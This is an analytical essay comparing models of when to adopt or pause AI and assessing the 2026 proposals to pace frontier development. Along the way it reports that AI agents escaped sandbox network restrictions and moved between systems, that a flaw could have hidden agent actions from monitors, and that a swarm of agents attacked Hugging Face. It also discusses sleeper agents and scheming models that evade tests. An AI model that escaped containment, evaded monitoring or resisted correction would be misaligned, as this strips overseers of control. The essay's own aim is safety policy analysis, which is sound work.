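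Faster improvement in a technology can slow its adoption. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so an industry that gets stuck with a fast-improving technology loses more. The benefits also lie mostly in a long and prosperous future, so a few years' delay loses relatively little. The effect does not apply to every industry or every year. The industries with the most to lose should wait longer, but when the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement speeds up adoption. With the example's figures, the formula implies that the first industry would switch after about 9 years if the technology improved quickly and after about 18 if it improved slowly.

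Private companies would adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong order. AI-written disinformation on social media could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms, so the platforms might adopt the technology early when they should adopt it last. A tax that differed by industry could correct this. If such a tax were too difficult, a government could let low-risk industries use the technology freely and ban it in the most dangerous ones for a set period.

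The weakest part of the model is its account of how people learn. They learn about the technology's dangers as time passes, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many industries have adopted it. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, since people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, but they acknowledge that adopting it in a few places first might teach people more. Their model also treats each year without a disaster as evidence that the technology is safe. That is reasonable for disinformation or cyberattacks, which people would eventually notice, but much less so for a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to do otherwise.

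The model may also understate the losses from delay, because it assumes that the technology keeps improving whether or not anyone uses it. A society that waits 40 years therefore gets a better version at the end. The model only works if the technology improves more slowly than the rate at which people discount the future, which is 4 percent a year in the example, so it cannot describe the very rapid growth that some AI developers expect.

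### When people learn only by using AI

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) changes the assumption about learning and often gets the opposite answer. His model has two periods. In the first, a government chooses how widely society will use AI. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out by the end of that period equals the share of possible uses that society has adopted, so society learns nothing if it doesn't use AI at all. Gans calls this learning by doing, and contrasts it with "lab learning", in which researchers find out without anyone adopting the technology.

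Suppose full use of AI brings a benefit of 10 in each period, but there is a 30 percent chance that it also does damage of 35 in each period. The expected result is 10 − 0.3 × 35 = −0.5 per period, so a government that could never learn more would not adopt AI at all.

Now suppose that people learn through use whether AI is harmful, and can stop using it if it is. If the government adopts AI everywhere at once, it expects to lose 0.5 in the first period. In the second, it stops if AI is harmful and gains 10 if it is not, for an expected gain of 7. The expected total is 6.5, so even a fairly pessimistic government should adopt AI quickly to learn.

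If society cannot stop once it has started, people learn the truth from full adoption too late to benefit, and the expected total is −1. The government can instead adopt AI in half of its possible uses. It then has an even chance of discovering any harm, and if it does, society is left with only half the damage. If it discovers nothing, it adopts AI everywhere in the second period. The expected total is about 1.1, so a limited trial is still worthwhile, though much less so than a reversible one.

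The answer changes again if the government can learn from laboratory tests while it waits. The last row of the table assumes that these tests are free and have a 50% chance of discovering any harm during the first period.

| How people learn | Use can be stopped | Use cannot be stopped |
|---|---|---|
| They do not | 0, by never adopting AI | 0, by never adopting AI |
| Only through use | 6.5, by adopting it everywhere | About 1.1, by adopting it in half of its uses |
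| Only in a laboratory | 3.25, by waiting | 3.25, by waiting |

If people can stop using AI, learning through use is better here because full use reveals all the harms, while laboratory testing reveals only half. If they cannot stop, laboratory testing is better because it provides the same information as the half-scale trial without committing anyone to using AI.

These figures describe a government that starts out slightly pessimistic. Gans finds that an optimistic government facing an irreversible choice should be more cautious when it can learn, because without learning it would adopt AI everywhere immediately. A pessimistic government may have reason to speed up, because without a trial it would never discover that its fears were wrong. In general, learning moves both governments towards a limited trial.

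He also has a sensible account of where each kind of learning works. Laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials, which behave much the same in a test as they do outside. They are worse at predicting how millions of people will change their behaviour. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test and still change how people treat one another over several years. GPT-4o's sycophancy fits this description fairly well.

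Gans finds that when AI is easy to withdraw, preparing for harm, for example by investing in cybersecurity, weakens the case for adopting AI quickly in order to learn. Preparation makes a trial less harmful, but it also makes learning from it less valuable, because there is less damage left to avoid.

In the small model's terms, Gans assumes that *d* rises with the scale of use and reaches 1 when everyone uses the technology. This is his weakest assumption. More users find more ordinary faults, but a million more conversations would reveal little about a flaw that appears only when a system has the power to resist correction. He also assumes that people act on a harm once they know about it, and that if they can withdraw AI, they do so before the next period. OpenAI's slow response to its agents' messages shows that neither is guaranteed. Gans is mainly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation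 and cyberattacks, and his argument is strong for harms of that size. He did not intend his model for catastrophes.

### Ninety-seven percent

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) directly addresses the possibility that AI kills everyone. In 2002 he argued that people cannot handle such risks by trial and error, so many readers were surprised that he now found reasons to hurry. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom counts only the interests of people already alive and leaves those of future generations for later work.

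His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have an average of 40 years left to live. This is roughly the difference between global life expectancy, about 73, and the median age, a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, everyone's risk of death falls to that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that constant rate, people would live for another 1 / 0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it increases life expectancy when

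(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* must be less than 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

The threshold depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 more years, for a total of 60, the same calculation would give a threshold of 33 percent. The calculation shows only that average life expectancy would rise, and Bostrom does not say that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. Few people would decide whether to risk their lives by looking only at the average. Most would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once.

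### How long to wait for more safety

Launching now and never launching are not the only choices. Bostrom's next model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting costs lives, because about 2.5 percent of people die each year if the average person has 40 years left. If *p* is the initial risk and *k* is the continuous rate at which research reduces it, the best delay in years is

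(1/*k*) × ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *k*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40, and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful one, 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch immediately.

The formula is easier to understand as a rule for when to stop waiting. Suppose research reduces the risk by 10 percent of its current value each year. When the risk has fallen to about 19 percent, another year of research would reduce it by about 2 percentage points. But the people who died during that year would have had about an 81 percent chance of surviving the launch, so the delay would also lose about 2 points. After that, waiting harms the people now alive more than it helps them. The table gives this stopping point for several rates of progress, and Bostrom's best delay for three levels of initial risk.

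| Yearly reduction in risk | Stop waiting when risk reaches | Delay if risk starts at 20% | Delay if risk starts at 50% | Delay if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are best only when the risk is high and research is fairly slow. If research is fast, it soon removes most of the risk. If it is very slow, waiting reduces the risk so little that people now alive do better by going ahead, even at a risk of 69 percent. This result follows from the assumptions, but many readers will start to doubt them here.

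Some of the results are very sensitive to how people value their lives. When the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, the best choice is to launch immediately. If people discount future years by 3 percent annually, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If they also expect life after the launch to be twice as good, launching immediately is best again, but if they are moderately averse to risk as well, the best wait is 4.4 years. When research is fast, these changes make little difference. Bostrom sensibly advises readers not to dwell on the exact numbers, which also means that nobody should use them to justify a particular launch date.

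### Fast to the capability, slow to use it

Bostrom's more detailed model divides the wait into two phases. In the first, AGI does not yet exist, and researchers have to study weaker systems. In the second, the system exists but its developers have not fully deployed it. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up sharply at the start of the second phase, because researchers can test the real system and use it to help them. He calls this a "safety windfall". The fastest progress might last weeks or months, followed by about a year of slower but still rapid progress, after which the easy problems run out.

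In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best choice is therefore to pause for a few months to a few years once the system exists. Speeding up the first phase to reach the windfall sooner can even be worthwhile. He summarises the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Bostrom's late pause is a serious answer to the worry that lessons from weak systems will not hold for strong ones, since researchers would be studying the strong system itself. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) calculates when learning later is better than learning first. Early knowledge protects people for longer, but some of it may become useless as AI grows more capable. If each unit of capability progress halves the value of that knowledge, an eighth is left after three units. Stronger models may also make safety research more productive. In the paper's main scenario, though, knowledge keeps its full value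 and research is equally productive throughout, so learning first is best. The case for a late pause therefore depends on a real and large windfall from studying the strong system, which Bostrom assumes but does not measure.

Bostrom also adds safety tests to the model. A system with an 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe has an 80 percent chance of failing each test, so repeated tests soon expose the most dangerous systems. The tests are much worse at distinguishing a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. Developers should then decide when to launch as the results come in rather than setting a fixed date, launching sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

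In his model, more dangerous systems are more likely to fail the tests. This would not be true of a scheming system that recognised it was being tested, so developers might launch early because of uninformative results.

He also models the catastrophe as happening at launch. He considers that having such powerful AI might make the world more dangerous during the pause, for example by spreading biological weapons, and finds that this shortens the best pause. But the system under study might itself cause the catastrophe before anyone decides to launch it. If a much stronger system could escape from a test as OpenAI's agents did, the decisive attempt would begin when developers first ran it, and pausing after that would be too late.

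### The people left out

The most common objection to Bostrom is that he leaves out future generations. If everyone dies, nobody is born afterwards, and his calculation doesn't count this as a loss. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to gamble everything on a small chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago if they had.

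Bostrom answered that he does not endorse this view as a complete guide to what people should do. He thinks ethics may be complicated enough that it helps to study one part at a time, and his earlier papers had mostly studied the interests of future people. He also argued that governments give little weight to people who might live in the distant future, and spend far more on those alive today. His critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. The paper also sometimes leaves out its qualifications, for example when it calls surgery the appropriate analogy.

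Bostrom can reasonably study only part of the problem, but the interests of future generations, which he left out, could easily change the answer. Another commenter re-ran his basic model, supposing that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay rises from 8 months to 11 years. People alive today could expect to live about 1,008 years instead of 1,120, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19 percent to 6 percent. Every delay in Bostrom's basic table became at least four years, so a modest concern for future people is enough to remove most of the hurry.

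More disturbingly, the same commenter pointed out that the basic model gives the same value to a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and a certainty that 97 percent of people die, provided the survivors gain equally long lives. Most people would find the second bargain monstrous, yet it is better for future generations, because the survivors could have children. Bostrom replied that the model leaves out fairness between people, and that deliberately killing a random group may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop. Both points are reasonable, but they also count against deciding such questions by adding up years of life.

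In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom complains that Bostrom does not mention that surgery normally requires the patient's consent. He argues that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence, though he accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept a 20 percent chance of everyone's death, or even 1 percent, in return for a thousand years of life.

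Jan Kulveit, another commenter, similarly objected that the paper lets a social planner decide about the operation and leaves out the patient's own preferences. Bostrom replied that a patient can use an analysis of the risks and still make the final decision, and that people can study the consequences of a launch without settling who should decide on one. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation. But consent matters more for a launch than for an ordinary operation, because a launch would affect everyone at once and people want different things. Bostrom notes that old or ill people have more reason to want an early launch than young and healthy people.

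Some critics also questioned whether the only alternative to superintelligence is a normal lifespan, since medicine might extend life considerably without it, perhaps with help from weaker AI. Bostrom agrees that this would justify a longer wait. He suggests that if a treatment reduced age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, people might then sensibly wait 50 years for a safer launch. He models the progress of safety research in great detail but does not estimate how likely such treatments are.

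### If the pause never comes

Bostrom's strategy has the developers speed up first and slow down at the end, when the pressure to launch will probably be greatest. If they then fail to pause, they get the risks of haste without the windfall.

Suppose, as another illustration, that hurrying would produce AGI now with a 40 percent risk, and that a one-year pause would reduce this to 15 percent. A slower approach would take three years, with a 25 percent risk at launch and no pause. Using Bostrom's death rate, hurrying gives people now alive a much better chance of surviving if the pause is certain, but they should prefer the slower approach if the pause is less than 42 percent likely.

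*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two states competing to develop and deploy AGI, and suggests why such confidence might be hard to achieve. In the model, waiting gives safety research more time, but both states are exposed to the same catastrophe. A state that waits is therefore still at risk if its rival goes ahead, and it may also lose the race.

Bostrom accepts that the pause may fail. In the simplest kind, the leading developer would use up its lead on safety work, but he estimates that current leads are a few months. Governments could impose a longer pause, but he lists many ways that could go wrong. They might pause too early and lose public support before a pause was useful, or exempt military projects. Development might move to less careful countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance very suddenly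 once it ended. For these reasons, he says his analysis does not support any particular policy. He still thinks two rival countries might manage to suspend their largest training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that both complied.

The opposite worry is that a pause would never end. In Bostrom's basic model it would end, because research reduces the risk during the wait. A recommended delay of three years would fall to two after one year and eventually to zero. One commenter wrongly argued that repeating this calculation each year would always give another three years. But Bostrom describes a more realistic way for a pause to continue indefinitely. The people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting, and when the pause is due to end, their successors may extend it.

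### Where the knowledge comes from

The three models disagree mainly because they assume that people learn about the danger in different ways. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that knowledge comes with time, so society should wait before exposing the industries with the most to lose. Gans assumes that it comes from use, so people learn nothing by waiting, and a government may have to adopt AI to find out whether it should. Bostrom assumes that people learn best when they have the finished system but are not yet using it widely, so he would build it quickly and then pause before wide use.

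Changing this assumption about where knowledge comes from would change the advice. If Gans's government could learn as much in a laboratory as from a half-scale trial, it would have no reason to start an irreversible trial. If only public use revealed the danger, Bostrom's pause would achieve little, and if people could learn as much from weaker systems as from the finished one, there would be no windfall of knowledge to gain by hurrying to build it. How much people lose by waiting also matters, especially in Bostrom's model, where more people die with each year of delay. But that loss mostly determines how long they should wait, and whether they learn anything by waiting depends on where the knowledge comes from.

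## The 2026 proposals to slow development and learn from existing models

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. The laboratories carried on. That May, OpenAI suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the leading developers might agree to limit how much AI capabilities grow each year, but they made no such agreement. By the end of 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were both asking for common limits.

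The 2026 proposals use the term "pacing" for deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith treats restraint as one of three "security factors", alongside progress in safety and better evaluation of risk. A slowdown mostly helps by leaving more time for the other two, so its value depends on what people could learn and fix in that time.

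### Why Amodei changed his mind

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the 2023 letter came too early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote that nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were capable of little deception, cheating or hacking. He wrote that slowing down to study their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

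He came to believe that slowing down was also necessary for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

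Amodei believed that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time to work on alignment. According to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, he wanted AI companies to use the time to operate more carefully, align models with human values, learn to interpret their inner workings, and test them for longer.

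In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other laboratories had already made a similar request in a letter warning that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

### Was it right to build this far?

Amodei's argument is a good reason to slow down now, because developers can study the current models whether or not anyone should have built them. The argument is a much weaker defence of how AI was developed over the last three years. To defend that, one would have to show that developers could not have learned the same lessons from weaker models, and that a slower route to the current models would have been worse.

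Weaker models could not have taught researchers everything. For example, nobody could have watched hundreds of agents coordinate an attack in 2023. But *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, used models from the period Amodei dismisses and showed that standard safety training can hide a planted fault instead of removing it. Researchers still do not fully understand GPT-2 Small. Amodei's comparison with bacteria is also less damaging than he intended, because biologists learned much of what they know about genes from bacteria.

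A six-month pause would only have delayed the current models by about six months. Developers could have used the time on work that does not need a powerful model, such as isolating their test environments and deciding who has the authority to stop a test. Several of the failures of 2026 involved basic matters like these. OpenAI's staff saw their agents' messages and let the test continue, and Anthropic connected models to the internet by mistake.

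Amodei could plausibly reply that people prepare badly for failures they have never seen, and that a pause in 2023 would have used up public patience before there was much to learn. But the argument from better lessons could justify delaying a pause indefinitely, because researchers will nearly always be able to learn more from a stronger model. In 2028 somebody could describe the models of 2026 as bacteria. Only the danger of the next model gives a reason to stop at a particular point, so Amodei's fear of a stronger swarm matters more to his case than the lessons from existing models. He also wants to slow down before the most dangerous system exists, whereas in Bostrom's timing model the most valuable pause comes afterwards.

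### Outsiders inside the companies

Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

These evaluators would have ongoing access, much like an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic already publishes reports hundreds of pages long, but Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

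Six METR researchers have had this kind of access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026). OpenAI made the same commitment. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes both but says neither company is giving evaluators everything an employee could see, partly to protect trade secrets.

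In October, METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, despite having limited access. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, so the public had to rely on the company's own account of the repairs.

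On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarises them roughly as follows:

1. Companies would assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally.
2. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
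3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
4. Companies would wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
5. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

Covering internal use is an important improvement, because rules that apply only to releases would have missed the main model behind the attack on Hugging Face.

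Mowshowitz supports the risk assessments and tests but doubts that they would force anyone to do anything. A company determined to game a risk report probably could, and he thinks Anthropic has already shown that it will write one safety framework to satisfy California's law and another for its real decisions. People learn from an assessment only if its writers are trying to find out whether the model is dangerous and somebody can stop the work if it is.

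### How far AI is speeding up AI research

The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, so its value depends on how much AI already contributes to AI research. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. 80,000 Hours reports that agents at OpenAI do about three days of work for every day a human researcher works.

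These figures measure different things at different companies. Adding three days of agents' work to one day of human work makes progress less than four times as fast, because the agents may do less valuable tasks and some experiments still have to wait for computing power. METR's figure is more useful for pacing, and it gives some idea of how hard it would be to gain the time Amodei wants. If critical capabilities are a year away at the present pace, gaining one extra year means halving that pace, and gaining two means cutting it to a third. A company that gave up all AI help would gain slightly less than a year.

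Amodei said that AI cannot yet build its own successor without human intervention and understanding, but might be able to in the near future. The pace of development could then rise much further, and any given rule would have to restrain faster progress.

### Waiting before a new model builds the next one

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period, shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone. During that time it will not use a new frontier model to make future models more capable, but it can use the model for alignment, security and safety work. Amodei said that the company may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

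This rule slows research less than it may seem to, because researchers can go on using the previous model. If the new model makes research *g* times as fast as the old one did, a wait of *w* days sets the company back by

*w* × (1 − 1/*g*) days.

The table gives this delay for three illustrative improvements in speed.

| Length of wait | New model speeds research by 10% | By 25% | By 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
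| 14 days | 1.3 days | 2.8 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 5.5 days | 12 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 8.2 days | 18 days | 45 days |

A waiting period therefore has its largest effect when a new model is much better than the last. This is sensible, because that is also when lessons from the last model are least likely to hold. But the rule would delay progress by far less than a year. If a company finished a new model every four months, and each made research 25 percent faster than the one before, waiting 90 days each time would stretch a year's progress to about 14 months. Waiting 14 days would add little more than a week.

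The AI Futures Project, which studies how AI might develop, has published a stronger version. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, proposes that companies should not use any model less than six months old for AI research. On the same assumptions, this would keep researchers one or two models behind and stretch a year's progress to nearly 17 months. Westover also suggests banning any model made after January 2026 from use in AI research, or capping the computing power used for such research at zero or at a tenth of its level at the end of 2026. A ban with a fixed cutoff date would hold research back more each year, as the permitted models fell further behind the newest ones.

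What people could learn during the wait matters as much as the delay itself. Two weeks is long enough to run many tests, and the exemption for safety work would let researchers watch the model do real tasks. But that is probably too short to understand a fault like the one behind the attack on Hugging Face, which took OpenAI about ten weeks. A 90-day wait would have covered those ten weeks, but would have helped only if somebody had been watching the agents and had the authority to act.

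Evaluators also have a longer record to study with an older model. By the time a six-month-old model was allowed to help with research, outside testers would have seen how it behaved in many other jobs. This is the clearest advantage of the longer lag for learning, although the record would reveal little about a model that had a reason to behave well during the lag.

Outsiders cannot easily check that Anthropic keeps to its rule. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company decides for itself what counts as safety work and what makes models more capable. Even a company acting in good faith can find this line hard to draw, because a better method of training a model to follow instructions might make it both safer and more capable. Evaluators inside the company could look at what the new model was working on, so the waiting period and the evaluators would be more useful together.

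### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI published a proposal the same day as Amodei's second essay. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds.

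OpenAI suggests measuring progress mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gave to the *n* fragments that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp[−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*].

A model has a perplexity of 10 if it always gives the correct fragment a probability of one in ten, and 5 if it always gives it one in five, so lower perplexity is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and has published its scores over time despite their value to competitors.

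Perplexity has the advantage of being a single number that companies could compare, if they all measured it on the same text and none had trained on that text. But it mostly reflects the first phase of training, not the later phase in which OpenAI had sometimes rewarded agents for breaking into forbidden systems. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in what they can do as agents and in how they behave. This is presumably one reason OpenAI also wants to use other evaluations.

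Developers would use perplexity only to decide when to stop and check. At the first threshold, they would check monitorability, or whether people can still reliably see what a model is doing. Monitorability is a good choice because OpenAI had found that its models became harder to monitor as they grew more capable. Developers could study it with the models they already have, for instance by planting faults and counting how many their monitors miss. But they would still have to demonstrate it on a model below the threshold and rely on it for one above, so the method, like iterative deployment, works only if lessons carry over from one model to the next.

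The proposal builds on an essay of 22 November in which Pachocki asked developers to agree on what monitoring improvements each threshold would require, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen if one did not. Without those details, nobody can tell whether the proposal would have stopped any model that exists today.

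### What OpenAI and Anthropic did with their pauses

OpenAI supported its proposal by citing its own pause in training. On 20 September, one of its unreleased models was training on a task that required it to find information about a person using only stored copies of web pages. When the search tool returned irrelevant results, the model found a gap in the network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, Kahn (2026) reports that this was the first such escape OpenAI had disclosed since it announced stronger isolation and monitoring on 18 August. OpenAI had already paused training for two weeks in late July.

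*OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case, the argument for believing the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models and decided not to restart the run in which the escape happened. The reward signal in that run had correctly penalised the behaviour, so the model had not simply been rewarded for breaking out.

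OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after a pause of 11 days, by its own count. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in the set-up of its own services. These let the agents escape, move between systems, reach the internet and communicate with one another. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions.

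The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but had not released a new version. They then released one, so the pause helped people with no connection to OpenAI.

This was a productive use of 11 days and a good example of how an existing model can help with repairs. But OpenAI learned much more about the containment around its models than about why a model that cannot finish a task looks for a way out. OpenAI reported that its agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, though a more capable agent might be able to exploit a more difficult route.

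Amodei said Anthropic's pause was longer and was not prompted by an incident. The company postponed the first phase of training its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. It moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It did not say how many were serious, but finding so many suggests that there was plenty of useful work that staff had not had time to do.

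Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin. It accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, because the company had already disclosed in its share prospectus a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Neither company's pause tested whether the company would stop for as long as a difficult alignment problem might require.

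### Is a checkpoint too late?

Westover mainly criticizes a kind of pacing in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy, and must halt development if it cannot. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is should brake early, because the brakes may work less well than expected.

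One reason is that a model its developer never deploys is still dangerous if somebody steals it or the methods for making it. Westover also thinks that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to approve, and dangerous work might continue "with a stamp of approval". He adds that such a system would discourage companies from running the tests most likely to produce an alarming result.

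OpenAI's experience in September supports him. Its safety case relied on an assumption that nobody knew was false until the model escaped. The company stopped when the safety case failed, but the model had already escaped. Stopping after the failure was tolerable when the model was asking a chatbot about a blog post, but it would not be for a system that could prevent its own correction.

Supporters of checkpoints reply that they slow only the models that need it. According to 80,000 Hours, a company that can prove its model safe loses hardly any time, while one with a serious problem has to wait until it solves it. A fixed delay slows both companies equally. Westover accepts that it might be better to continue development until AI can help secure the companies' systems, and then pause. He also objects that checkpoints could hold up development for too long. But checkpoints depend on tests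 that can tell a safe model from a dangerous one, which is harder when models recognise that they are being tested. An early limit on the speed of development requires much less knowledge, so it makes more sense while the tests are poor.

Amodei's plan combines the two approaches, since the waiting period applies to every powerful new model and the thresholds apply when a company wants to go further. His critics mostly think the combination is too weak. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, not one or two. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

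Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how the company would discover this, which is a serious gap in a plan for learning. If some test result would make Anthropic stop, it could name that result now so that the evaluators could look for it.

### Rivals, China and the law

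A company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up. Today a month's pause sets a company back roughly a month, but 80,000 Hours points out that if a rival's AI could do all of the rival's research, thousands of copies of it might make several months' progress in that time. OpenAI wrote into its safety framework in 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI said the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and gave this as the reason for common standards.

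Companies can withstand losing some of their lead. Amodei said that Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of its lead by holding Mythos back from February to June, yet the company still made a record-breaking stock market debut in November. The loss matters more for pauses lasting years, which no company has tried.

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a joint promise to train models more slowly might look like such an agreement, even if its purpose was safety. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. A law that imposed the same limits on every company would avoid this problem, and a company can let evaluators in or delay its own training without an agreement with its rivals.

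Such a law may not get the political support it needs. President Trump rejected the slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Punto Informatico suggests that a law has better prospects in the new Congress, which will have a Democratic majority, but Trump could veto it. His government has been more open to inspection than to delay. Amodei says a White House accord on superintelligence advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and he welcomes its work on a hotline with China for reporting incidents. The hotline could help each country learn from the other's failures even without a slowdown.

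In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI recommends that governments adopt the safeguards people already agree on, learn from experience and strengthen the rules as AI improves. This gradual approach applies iterative deployment to legislation and has the same weakness, because the rules will be out of date if AI improves faster than governments can revise them.

The hardest objection to answer concerns China. Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first, and wants to combine pacing development with restrictions on the chips and chipmaking equipment sold to China. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Export controls may therefore make a domestic slowdown safer but an agreement with China harder to reach.

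Westover puts the American lead at several months, and argues that it is larger than it looks because much Chinese progress depends on following American work. If so, slowing down in the United States would slow China somewhat too. Mowshowitz also thinks the United States has more room to slow down than Amodei allows. But a lead of several months is shorter than the one or two years Amodei wants, so unless Chinese developers also slowed down, the United States would lose its lead before it had gained that time. His plan therefore depends more on international cooperation than his second essay suggests. Lifland would try hard for a deal first and, if China refused, would have the United States develop AI as slowly as it could without losing.

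### A larger jump afterwards

OpenAI previously argued that a pause in training leads to a larger jump in capability when training resumes. After such a jump, lessons learned from existing models during the pause might not apply to the first new model. This risk is small for Anthropic's six-week delay but could be large for a pause of several years.

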